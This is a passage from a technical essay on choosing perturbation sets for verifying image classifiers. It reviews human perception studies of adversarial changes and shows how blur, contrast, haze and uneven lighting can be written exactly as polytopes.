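Fezza and colleagues conclude that *p*-norms are unsuitable and that the fidelity measures are a solid alternative. This seems right for L∞, but L2 did well in their results. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.958, and only Most Apparent Distortion scored higher, at 0.973. L2 necessarily tied with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is computed from the same sum of squared differences. The ratio had a higher linear correlation (0.962 against 0.914), but since the two contain the same information, the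 gap must come from the curves fitted between each measure and the ratings.

SSIM also did well here, with a rank correlation of 0.939, although it had failed in the study by Sen and colleagues. The two results are compatible. The attacks ranged from invisible to very annoying and all produced noise of some kind, so any measure that grows with the strength of the noise would rank them roughly correctly. Sen and colleagues compared different kinds of change at the point where people first notice them. A perturbation set for invisible changes has to place that point correctly, so their test is more relevant.

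Both studies used few images, which weakens the finding that the 3-norm fits best, since other photographs or directions might favour another *p*. The small sample hardly weakens the case against the hypothesis, because a single counterexample disproves a claim about all images. Sen and colleagues also had no control over their participants' screens or viewing distance, but Fezza and colleagues did, and L∞ still came last in their study.

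In both studies, people could see the original image, which someone checking images in practice often cannot. Without the original, people would probably miss larger changes, but there is no obvious reason why changes in all directions would become equally visible.

Individual observers differ too, though perhaps not by much. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, twenty people each looked at ten original images and, for each one, picked the five closest images from a set of up to twenty. On average, a person's picks differed from the group's by about 0.7 of an image, while the five images closest in L1 norm differed from the group's by about 1.2. Individuals therefore matched the group better than the norm did, but only modestly.

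### An edge that moves by one pixel

Small movements are much harder for norm balls to capture than these changes, none of which moved anything within the picture. If the edge between the black left half and the white right half of a 28 by 28 image shifts by one pixel, one column of 28 pixels changes by the full range. The L∞ distance is then 1, as in the first section's example, the L1 distance is 28, and the L2 distance is √28, or about 5.3. An L2 ball of that radius also contains every image made by changing each of the 784 pixels by up to about 0.19, in any pattern.

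Changing *p* would not help. If the edge stays where it was and a white square of 5 by 5 pixels is added to the middle of the black half, 25 pixels change by the full range. The *p*-norm of this change is 25^(1/*p*), compared with 28^(1/*p*) for the shifted edge. The image with the square is therefore closer to the original for every finite *p*, and for L∞ the two images are equally close. Any *p*-norm ball around the original that contains the image with the shifted edge also contains the image with the square.

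Whether a person would notice a one-pixel shift depends on how large the image appears. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) showed people natural photographs next to altered copies and asked which was the altered one. People answered correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty, when the copy was shifted by 0.23 degrees of visual angle, rotated by 3.6 degrees or enlarged by 3%. At that shift threshold, people would detect a one-pixel shift in an image 28 pixels wide 75% of the time only if the image spanned more than 6 degrees of the visual field.

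Earlier experiments with synthetic patterns, however, found a threshold of 0.024 degrees, so a careful observer might well see a sharp edge move. It is therefore safer to say that the original and shifted images look much alike than that nobody can tell them apart.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also calculated how large these movements must be for a pixel distance to reach the threshold of visibility. They used the root-mean-square difference, which is the L2 distance up to a constant factor, and calibrated it on a database of human ratings for many kinds of distortion. On ImageNet pictures, it reached the threshold at a shift of 0.036 degrees and a rotation of 0.19 degrees. People need a shift about six times as large, or a rotation about 19 times as large, to notice the change.

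### Are very small balls invisible?

If ε is small enough, nobody can see any change in a norm ball. For example, with 256 levels per colour, an L∞ ball of radius below 1/255 contains no stored image except the original. But this only supports using norm balls if it also holds at a radius large enough to matter for classifiers.

Very small radii matter because a proof for an L∞ radius of 1/255 or 2/255 would cover changes that most people miss and that ruin an unprotected classifier. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked an ordinary classifier that correctly named the species in 73.72% of bird photographs. At a radius of 1/255, its accuracy fell to 0.15%. They also showed 330 online participants single photographs and asked whether each had been perturbed. Participants did poorly at the smallest radii,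 spotted the change more often than not from 4/255, and were right over 80% of the time at 8/255. For photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that participants performed at chance level at 4/255.

By comparison, the radius of 0.1 that Tjeng and colleagues verified on MNIST equals 25.5 steps of 1/255. The visibility thresholds come from photographs, not digits, but changes of that size are likely visible in at least some directions.

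Researchers have not agreed on a radius at which L∞ changes become visible, because visibility depends heavily on the pattern of the change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged only 27.4% of the images from one attack at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Both rates are far lower than the one Redgrave and Czajka found at 8/255. The two studies used different images and instructions, so the attack may not fully explain the gap.

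A second experiment in the same paper compared four attacks at the same L∞ radius, 16/255. Ten participants had to pick the half of the images that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so images at the same radius looked very different to people. Because participants had to pick exactly half, these percentages compare the attacks with one another but don't measure how visible each one was.

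Some recent papers are more careful about calling small changes imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, includes changes of 8/255 but does not call them imperceptible, on the grounds that an L∞ bound alone does not measure distortion. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes changes of the same size as small but sometimes visible on close inspection.

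A norm ball that contains only changes people don't notice must be small enough for the most visible direction, so it leaves out many other unnoticed changes. Half the participants in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed the change to the panda's central square at 6/255 or less, so the radius must be below that. Yet half of them did not see the scattered red dots until the change was nearly ten times as large. When only a single red value changed, many gave up at 128/255 without seeing anything. The small ball is thus an inner approximation of the set of unnoticed changes, and a proof for the ball does not cover most of that set. Even the claim that people notice nothing inside the ball rests on a sample of patterns, because no experiment has tried every direction.

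People still notice the changes when attacks have no norm bound. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people judge images from six attacks that don't limit the pixel norm. Three of the attacks recolour the picture, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. People judged the images from all six attacks to be more modified than real photographs.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, doubts that perturbations should be limited to invisible ones. An attacker can replace a traffic sign with an obviously altered one when nobody is watching, and a self-driving car still has to read it correctly. Borji would require a classifier to be right on every altered image that keeps its true label, including visibly blurred, rotated or scaled ones. On that view, a norm ball of invisible changes is far too small,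 and the perturbation set should extend to the point where people no longer recognise the same object.

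## How far can an image change before people see a different object?

To find the point where recognition fails, an experimenter has to ask people what an altered image shows, not whether they notice a change, because a person may spot a slight blur at once and still recognise the cat in a much blurrier picture.

### Is every image in the ball similar?

Two images can look similar without being close in a norm, as the one-pixel shifts in the earlier sections showed. Sharif and colleagues give another example, two CIFAR-10 photographs that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. The photographs still plainly show a dog and a horse, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each have changed. The L∞ distance from the original is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the L2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43.

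Sharif and colleagues tested whether closeness is sufficient for similarity, so that every image in the ball is similar to the original, in a study with 399 online participants. Each participant saw 25 pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. The study didn't ask how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways, such as both containing the colour blue. One group saw the originals, another saw copies altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw copies altered to fool both a network and people. An original and its altered copy are not similar if the groups disagree about what the picture shows, and are probably similar if they agree, though people might still see a difference.

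Both kinds of altered photograph were within the same distance of the original. The attack raised the SSIM score to keep a copy recognisable and lowered it to mislead people. A member of the team redrew each digit by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. The last three columns show how often participants chose the correct label.

| Norm and images | Distance from original | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
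|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The redrawn digits had turned into other digits, and participants were almost as confident about them as about the originals (4.19 versus 4.47 on a five-point scale). For the photographs, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become hard to recognize without clearly turning into something else. In both cases, a ball large enough to include the copies people could recognize also included copies they often misidentified.

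These balls were large. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The study's L∞ radius was about three times as large, and its L2 radius twelve times. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller radii might make it impossible to fool people, though such radii might also exclude some genuine attacks.

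### When a proof certifies a mistake

If a ball contains images of a different object, a proof of robustness on that ball is worse than useless. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study images that people relabel while the classifier keeps its old answer. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example. For each original *x*, they define the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class:

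$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \text{people assign } x+\Delta \text{ to a different class}\}.$$

ε*(*x*) is the distance from an image *x* to the nearest image that people assign to a different class, ignoring images that people can't assign to any class. Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier keeps its correct answer for *x* throughout a ball around *x* with a radius larger than ε*(*x*). The ball contains an image that people assign to a different class, so the verifier has also proved that the classifier gets that image wrong.

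With the L∞ norm, a large enough radius always allows changes that make the original object unrecognizable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets every pixel reach mid-grey, so the balls around all images contain the same uniform grey picture. No classifier can be robust around both a 3 and a 5 at that radius, because it would have to give the grey picture both labels.

Slightly smaller balls avoid this contradiction but can still include other digits. For example, we can move every pixel of a white digit on a black background towards a different digit by at most 0.4. Strokes only in the old digit fade to 0.6, strokes only in the new one appear at 0.4, and shared strokes stay white. A person sees two overlaid digits of similar strength. But a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white recovers the old digit exactly, so its answer cannot change.

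Tramèr and colleagues used a program to make such blends from 100 MNIST test digits. For each, the program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized digits of another class to find a close match, then moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

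At a radius of 0.3, people relabelled 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, they relabelled 37% and 88%, respectively. They relabelled none of the unmodified digits. The large gap at 0.4 shows that the program missed many of the images in these balls that people would relabel, and even the handmade rate is only a lower bound.

The researchers then tested a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained to be provably robust. It was proven to give the correct test label everywhere in the L∞ ball of radius 0.4 around at least 87% of the MNIST test digits. On the program's 100 images at this radius, 96% of the classifier's answers matched the original labels, but only 63% matched what people saw. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees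 the wrong answer for many of these images.

Among the program's images that people had relabelled at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network with no defence gave the same label as people for 33%, while two networks designed for L∞ robustness did so for none. At 0.4, the undefended network matched people's labels for 51%, compared with 8% for the defence called Binary-ABS.

A classifier can have this fault and still score well on MNIST because few images in the dataset lie between digits. The digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and they have regularities that people don't use. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and an L∞ change of 0.4 barely changes that number. Training on slightly rotated and shifted copies brought networks closer to people's answers, but networks trained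 to be robust at large radii still agreed with people less than the undefended network did.

The radius of 0.1 that Tjeng and colleagues verified is probably small enough to avoid this problem. A blend at that radius leaves the old strokes at 0.9 and draws the new ones at only 0.1, so people would almost certainly read the old digit. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for radii below 0.1 were more likely than the undefended network to ignore a change of digit at 0.3 or 0.4. So the training that makes a sound proof possible at 0.1 can also cause errors at larger radii.

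### How often people misread the standard benchmark

For photographs, most work on L∞ robustness uses CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that set a record on this benchmark. It correctly labelled 93.68% of the unaltered test images and 73.71% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, had altered them. Under attack, it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

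Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these 2,629 images and then the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the altered versions too. The people labelled 64% of the altered images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right and confident. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

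Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. This assumes that people would correctly identify all 7,371 altered images that the classifier got right, which nobody checked, and any errors on those images would lower the figure. But part of the shortfall from 100% is unrelated to the attack, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and people also misread some of the originals. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the originals, which implies that roughly a third of their errors would have occurred anyway.

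The attack also targeted the classifier, not the people. Images from the same ball that were made to mislead people would probably lower people's score further, as such images did at the larger radii that Sharif and colleagues used.

People may misread so many of these images because the classifier is robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with faint noise that means nothing to a person. Robust networks resist most such noise, so an attack on one is more likely to succeed by changing the object in the image.

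The team also estimated the limits of current training methods by training networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitting curves to the results. The curves predict that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90% with unlimited computation and perfect training data. Even reaching the human estimate would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then available.

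They take the match between this limit and the human score as support for both. The support is weak, because the curves extrapolate far beyond any network they trained, and another of their fitted curves, converted to accuracy in the same way, levels off at about 87%.

The record appears to have lasted. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed this classifier first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. A month later, *VanillaBench* counted 98 classifiers on the leaderboard for this radius, none published after 2024. A better classifier may exist that nobody has submitted. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the record holder's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

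The invalid images also limit how much of the test set a verifier could certify for a good classifier. At least 727 of the 10,000 balls contain an image that the labellers failed to recognise. A classifier that agreed with the labellers would fail on those balls, so a verifier could certify it on at most about 93% of the test set. The true limit is probably lower, because AutoAttack supplied only one image per ball and a complete verifier considers every image in the ball. To exceed the limit, a classifier would have to keep the original label on images in which people see another object or none at all.

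### Measuring what people tolerate

An experimenter could also use people's answers to set the size of the perturbation set. This requires the kind of curve Borji describes, which plots the share of correct answers against the size of a change. The curve starts high and falls as the change grows, for both people and classifiers. Borji's curves are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a classifier's accuracy could fall at much smaller changes than people's. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) bases requirements for vision systems on human experiments with changes such as blur, noise and brightness. Under these requirements, a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the system's either.

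Here is how such an experiment could set the size of a perturbation set, with invented numbers. Suppose people correctly name 97% of a set of photographs. They still name 97% when every pixel is brighter by 0.2, then 95% at 0.3 and 80% at 0.4. If the designer accepts a loss of two percentage points, the tolerated range ends at 0.3. Ignoring pixels that reach full white, the perturbation set for an image *x* is then

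$$\{x+t\,(1,\dots,1) : 0\le t\le 0.3\}.$$

This set contains only brighter copies of the original image *x*. They form a line segment, which is a polytope. But the smallest L∞ ball around *x* that contains the segment has radius 0.3, and on MNIST, people saw a different digit in some of the images at that radius.

The two-point allowance is a choice, and an average can hide how errors are distributed. With 100 photographs, a loss of two points might mean that a few people hesitated over many pictures, or that two pictures became unreadable to everyone. The answer also depends on how long people may look. Bartoldson and colleagues note that altered images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to answer.

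People may still recognise an object after a certain blur or a certain darkening, but not after both. A box of parameters that allows the full range of each change would include the picture with both. The experimenter therefore has to test combinations, or use a smaller polytope that cuts off the corner where both changes are large.

This approach fails for noise because an experiment can only sample it. A brightness range has one parameter, so an experimenter can test it almost completely, but noise has as many parameters as the image has colour values. People tolerate a great deal of random noise, but a verifier has to consider every pattern of the same size, including patterns that depict a new object. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple replaces the bird. The L2 norm of this change is 19, and random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.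 They also cite a pattern by Co and colleagues that changes no colour value by more than 16/255 but makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, an effect that random noise of that size does not have.

A measured tolerance for random noise therefore can't determine the radius of a norm ball. It could support a statement about how often a classifier fails on random noise, but not a proof for every image in a set.

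### A different radius for each image

One reply to these results is that a single radius for every image is too crude. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image so that altered versions stay imperceptible. A verifier can easily use a different radius for each image, since it checks one image at a time and the radius is just a number in the constraints. For recognition, the natural upper limit on the radius is ε*(*x*).

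Finding ε*(*x*) is difficult. Any image that people relabel gives an upper bound, because a safe ball must exclude it. But correctly recognised images never give a lower bound, however many there are, since the next image tested might show a different object. Sharif and colleagues note that without an automatic method, people might have to give feedback on every image. This is feasible on a small scale. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, a person was repeatedly asked to pick the candidates closest to an original, and the search typically found a misclassified image after about ten questions. But finding one misclassified image is much easier than showing that a whole ball contains no image of a different object.

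The distances between labelled images give an automatic limit on the radius of a ball, but the limit is too loose. Balls around images with different labels must not overlap, so if they have equal radii, each radius must be less than half the distance between the images. When one MNIST digit has a white pixel where another has a black one, their L∞ distance is 1, so any radius below 0.5 is allowed. Yet at 0.4, people gave 88% of the handmade images a different label.

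Even if the radius were chosen perfectly for each image, the ball would exclude the rotated dog along with images of other objects. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about any distance that ranks some image of another class closer than an image of the same class. A ball small enough to exclude the other class leaves out images that the classifier should also get right, and a larger ball includes images on which the classifier should change its answer.

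Sharif and colleagues considered using several measures together, but this has a similar problem. The union of two sets still contains any dissimilar images found in either set, and their intersection still excludes any similar images that either set leaves out. Fixing this therefore requires shrinking each set until it contains no image of a different object, then adding more sets to cover the similar images left out. The small boxes around an original and its shifted copies from the first section could work this way, each with its own radius.

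Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance would solve image classification if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. A classifier could then store one example of each class and correctly label every new image by finding the nearest example. The same reasoning applies to a perturbation set that contains every image people would give the same label as the original. Ten such sets, one for each digit, would form a perfect digit classifier, so nobody would need to verify a network. A usable perturbation set can therefore cover only some of the images in which people recognise the object.

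## Can blur and lighting changes be written exactly as polytopes?

Blurred, brighter and hazier copies of a picture are an obvious choice for a perturbation set, because people still recognise the object in many of them and a few numbers describe each change. Many sets of these copies can be written exactly as polytopes. The main exceptions are blurs of varying width and some combinations of changes that multiply two unknown quantities.

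### Why convolution fits

Most blurs are convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The weights form a small table, the kernel. For an image *x* and a kernel *k*, the new value of pixel *i* is

$$x'_i=\sum_j k_j\,x_{i+j}.$$

When the original image is fixed, the blurred image is linear in the kernel weights, so a polytope of kernels produces a polytope of blurred images.

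Take a signal of three pixels, (0, 1, 0), which shows a white line on black. Let the kernel be (*t*/3, 1 − 2*t*/3, *t*/3), with *t* from 0 to 1, and count pixels beyond the edge as black. The blurred images are

$$x'(t)=\left(\tfrac t3,\;1-\tfrac{2t}3,\;\tfrac t3\right),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

They form a line segment from the original to the uniform grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A MILP can describe this segment with one extra variable and no binary variables.

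The middle pixel falls by 2/3 along the segment, so the smallest L∞ ball around the original that contains the segment has radius 2/3. That ball also contains (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), a dark line on a lighter background. The blur never produces such an image, because it never makes the middle pixel darker than its neighbours.

A larger polytope of kernels can bring the reversal back. If the three weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, the images form a triangle whose corners are the original and two copies shifted by one pixel. The midpoint between the shifted copies is (1/2, 0, 1/2), a double image with a black gap where the line was. The description is still exact, but the set now includes an image that looks quite different from the original.

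Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to verify networks against all such kernels at once. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* that this earlier method finds the lowest and highest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel take any value between them, independently of the other pixels. In the three-pixel example, every range runs from 0 to 1, so the perturbation set contains every valid image.

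### Blur, camera shake and sharpening

Brückner and Lomuscio instead verify one specific change at a time. They choose a target kernel and a strength *z* from 0 to 1. At strength 0 the kernel leaves the image alone, at strength 1 it equals the target, and in between each weight changes at a constant rate. For camera shake along a diagonal, the 3 by 3 kernel is

$$K(z)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&z/3\\0&1-2z/3&0\\z/3&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

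This is the kernel from the three-pixel example, laid along a diagonal. The general formulas for an *s* by *s* kernel, where *s* is odd, are as follows.

| Change | Centre weight | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 1 − (1 − 1/*s*²)*z* | *z*/*s*² each |
| Camera shake | 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)*z* | *z*/*s* along one line, 0 elsewhere |
| Sharpening | 1 + *z* | −*z* shared equally among nearby pixels, 0 towards the corners |

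The weights add up to 1 at every strength, so plain areas keep their brightness.

Because convolution is linear, the image at strength *z* is a blend of the original and the fully changed image:

$$x'(z)=(1-z)\,x+z\,x_{\text{full}}.$$

A strength of 0.4 therefore means a mix of 60% original and 40% fully blurred copy. A photograph blurred by camera shake would look like this if the camera stayed still for 60% of the exposure and moved during the rest. A camera that moved steadily over a shorter distance would leave a shorter streak, and that picture generally doesn't lie on the segment.

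To verify a network on the segment, Brückner and Lomuscio place one linear layer before the network that takes *z* as its only input and outputs the image *x′*(*z*). A standard verifier can then check the combined network over a range of strengths. If it can't settle the whole range at once, it splits the range and checks each part separately. This technique, called input splitting, works particularly well with only one input.

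Brückner and Lomuscio ran these checks with Venus, a verifier that can use both mixed-integer programming and linear bounds, and enabled its linear-bound solver. One benchmark has 45 queries about three small MNIST networks. The others use CIFAR-10, with 30 queries about three small convolutional networks (oval21), 72 about a network trained to resist attacks (sri_resnet_a) and 50 about ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of queries for which Venus proved that the network's prediction stays the same at every strength from 0 to the limit.

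| Network and change | Size 3, up to 0.4 | Size 3, up to 1 | Size 9, up to 0.4 | Size 9, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, box blur | 98% | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| MNIST, diagonal shake (45°) | 100% | 98% | 93% | 36% |
| MNIST, sharpening | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| oval21, box blur | 100% | 73% | 70% | 33% |
| oval21, diagonal shake (45°) | 100% | 77% | 73% | 37% |
| oval21, sharpening | 100% | 97% | 93% | 87% |
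| sri_resnet_a, box blur | 88% | 75% | 88% | 25% |
| sri_resnet_a, diagonal shake (45°) | 89% | 83% | 88% | 29% |
| sri_resnet_a, sharpening | 94% | 92% | 92% | 81% |
| ResNet18, box blur | 90% | 64% | 86% | 20% |
| ResNet18, diagonal shake (45°) | 90% | 80% | 86% | 34% |
| ResNet18, sharpening | 92% | 92% | 88% | 80% |

None of these queries reached the 30-minute time limit, so Venus found a counterexample wherever a proof is missing. Kernel size and strength affected the results much more than network size did. Even the slowest series on ResNet18 took only about five minutes per image.

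On the same four benchmarks, the earlier method proved none of its 788 queries at any kernel size. It found counterexamples for 784 and ran out of time on the other four. But the two methods check different properties. The earlier one covers many more kernels and ignores the links between pixels, so many of its counterexamples may be images that no blur could produce. It also doesn't cover sharpening, which can make a pixel brighter or darker than anything in its neighbourhood.

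Checking each kind of change separately can reveal weaknesses that a norm ball hides. With the largest kernel at full strength, the MNIST networks were robust to horizontal shake for 80% of the queries and to vertical shake for 58%, but only 36% and 29% for the two diagonals. (Brückner and Lomuscio define the angles in an appendix, where 90° means a horizontal streak.)

Sharpening can push pixel values outside the valid range. At full strength, a size-3 kernel gives a white pixel surrounded by black the value 2, which ordinary image software would clip to 1. The layer that Brückner and Lomuscio describe passes the 2 on to the network, so the proof covers images that cannot exist and may miss the ones that the software would store. Clipping values to between 0 and 1 would still leave a finite union of polytopes, and a verifier could encode the clipping with two ReLUs per pixel.

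### Contrast and haze

A brightness change adds the same amount *b* to every pixel, and a simple contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same gain *g*. Applying both to an image *x* gives *gx* + *b*, which is linear in *g* and *b*, so varying each over a range produces a parallelogram of images.

Sometimes the linear form is harder to see. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, study haze, contrast and blur on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 pictures. They use formal verification only for haze and test the other two at individual levels. Their formula for contrast at level ε, before cutting values off at 0 and 1, is

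$$x'=\frac{x-\varepsilon/2}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The contrast change *x′* = 1/2 + (*x* − 1/2)/(1 − ε) is not linear in ε, but substituting *g* = 1/(1 − ε) gives *x′* = 1/2 + *g*(*x* − 1/2), which is linear in *g*. A complete verifier could therefore handle this change exactly for any limit on ε below 1.

Haze blends the image with a uniform colour *C*, so that *x′* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*. Paterson and colleagues fix the colour, which makes the set a line segment. If the colour is unknown, the set is still a polytope, with four parameters. The formula then multiplies the two unknowns ε and *C*, but substituting *w* = ε*C*, with 0 ≤ *w* ≤ ε in each of the three colour channels, removes the product here too.

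Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier, to find the lowest haze level at which a network fails. They compared two small networks on 30 traffic signs and found that the L∞ radius poorly predicted how much haze a network could withstand. On one sign, both networks failed at an L∞ radius of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other up to 0.225. On another sign, the network with the smaller L∞ radius (0.002 against 0.006) withstood more haze (0.623 against 0.525).

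They also compared the proofs with ordinary testing. The tests searched for the lowest level of haze that causes a failure by repeatedly halving an interval, which assumes that a network that classifies an image correctly at one level also does so at all lower levels. This gave the right answer for all 30 traffic signs. But for one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, testing put the first failure at 0.365, whereas Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network misclassified the truck as a car from 0.0723 to at least 0.15, but classified it correctly at 0.18 and 0.2. Testing a few samples can therefore miss a failure even when the images lie on a straight line. This network labelled only about half of the unaltered test images correctly.

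### Uneven lighting

Light rarely falls evenly on a scene. A bias field models smooth variation by multiplying each pixel by a polynomial in its position. For a row of *n* pixels, the formula is

$$x'_i=x_i\left(a_0+a_1\tfrac in+a_2\left(\tfrac in\right)^2+\dots+a_k\left(\tfrac in\right)^k\right).$$

The field may curve across the picture, but each pixel's position is known, so the new pixel values are linear in the coefficients. For example, suppose three pixels all have the value 0.5, with *a*₀ = 1, *a*₁ = 0.3 and no higher terms. The factors are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the new values are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65.

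Bias fields originally described uneven brightness in magnetic resonance scans. In *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues encode them as network operations so that existing verifiers can check robustness to them. Their tool, VeriNetBF, could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and medical scans. A third-order field on a two-dimensional image has only 16 coefficients, one for each combination of a horizontal and a vertical power from 0 to 3.

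A small range for the coefficients doesn't guarantee a small change in the picture. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 benchmark that uses 16 coefficients and a radius of 0.06. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) restates the definition from 2021, which measures positions from one corner. If the benchmark follows that definition, brightness can change by about 6% near that corner, where only the constant term matters much, and by 21% in the middle of the picture. In the opposite corner all 16 terms add up, so brightness can be multiplied by anything from 0.04, which is almost black, to 1.96.

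People have no obvious reason to tolerate more uneven lighting on one side of a photograph than on the other. Limiting the factor at each pixel directly, say to between 0.8 and 1.2, would make more sense. Each limit is a linear inequality in the coefficients, so the set would still be a polytope.

An exact description of a perturbation set only helps if the verifier preserves the information in it. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove this for interval bound propagation, a fast method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each pixel and neuron. For a uniform brightness change of up to λ, it gives the same output bounds as for the whole L∞ ball of radius λ, because it keeps the range of each pixel but not the constraint that all pixels change together. Bounds written as linear expressions preserve much of this constraint, and a MILP preserves it exactly. In Henriksen and Lomuscio's experiments,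 networks trained with the better bounds reached up to 31% higher certified robustness to bias fields.

### Where exactness ends

A Gaussian blur gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones, following a bell curve of width σ. At distance *d* from the centre, the weight is proportional to exp(−*d*²/(2σ²)), which is not linear in σ. Paterson and colleagues vary σ in their blur tests.

With a three-pixel kernel, every blur width σ gives an image on the segment from the first example despite the non-linearity, because the two side weights are equal and the three weights add up to 1. With a five-pixel kernel, the blurred images no longer all lie on one segment. For example, blurring (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with σ = 0.85 gives about (0.03, 0.24, 0.47, 0.24, 0.03). Blending the original with a five-pixel average until the centre has the same value gives about (0.13, 0.13, 0.47, 0.13, 0.13), where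 the outermost values are much larger. As σ grows, the Gaussian images trace a curve that no finite union of polytopes equals.

A small polytope can still enclose it. Every symmetric five-pixel kernel whose weights never increase away from the centre is a weighted average of three kernels: no blur, the three-pixel average and the five-pixel average. Together, these weighted averages form a triangle that contains the Gaussian of every width. The Gaussian above, for example, is 23.5% no blur, 61.8% three-pixel average and 14.7% five-pixel average. Brückner and Lomuscio's layer could encode the triangle with two parameters, although their experiments use only one. The triangle is an outer approximation, so a proof for it would cover every five-pixel Gaussian blur. It also contains kernels that aren't Gaussian, which could cause false alarms, but the images they produce would still be plausible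 because those kernels are symmetric blurs too.

Multiplying unknown quantities can also make a set curved. If a blur of unknown strength is combined with a lighting field of unknown slope, the new pixel values contain the product of the strength and the slope. The substitution that worked for haze doesn't work here in general, because the slope affects each pixel differently.

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, studied a non-linear blur in a real infrared product that detects wildfires from aircraft. A distant fire covers less than a pixel, but the sensor's optics smear it over a 5-by-5-pixel patch. The manufacturer supplies a function that calculates the patch's 25 values from the fire's position within the pixel and a blur width that differs slightly between sensors. Verifiers can't easily handle this function, so the researchers trained a small network with 18,521 parameters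 to approximate it from two position coordinates, the blur width and the fire's intensity. If the network consists of linear layers and ReLUs, the patches it can produce form a finite union of polytopes, and a verifier can handle the approximation exactly.

The imitating network still differs from the original function. Refaeli and colleagues report that its training and validation errors are below the sensor's noise floor, but they give no figure. Errors on sampled inputs also don't rule out a larger error elsewhere, and the researchers leave verification of the network to future work. For now, the set is neither an outer nor an inner approximation, so neither a proof nor a counterexample is guaranteed to hold for the manufacturer's function. With a proven limit on the error, the verifier could let each of the 25 pixels vary by that much more, and its proofs would then hold for the manufacturer's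 function.

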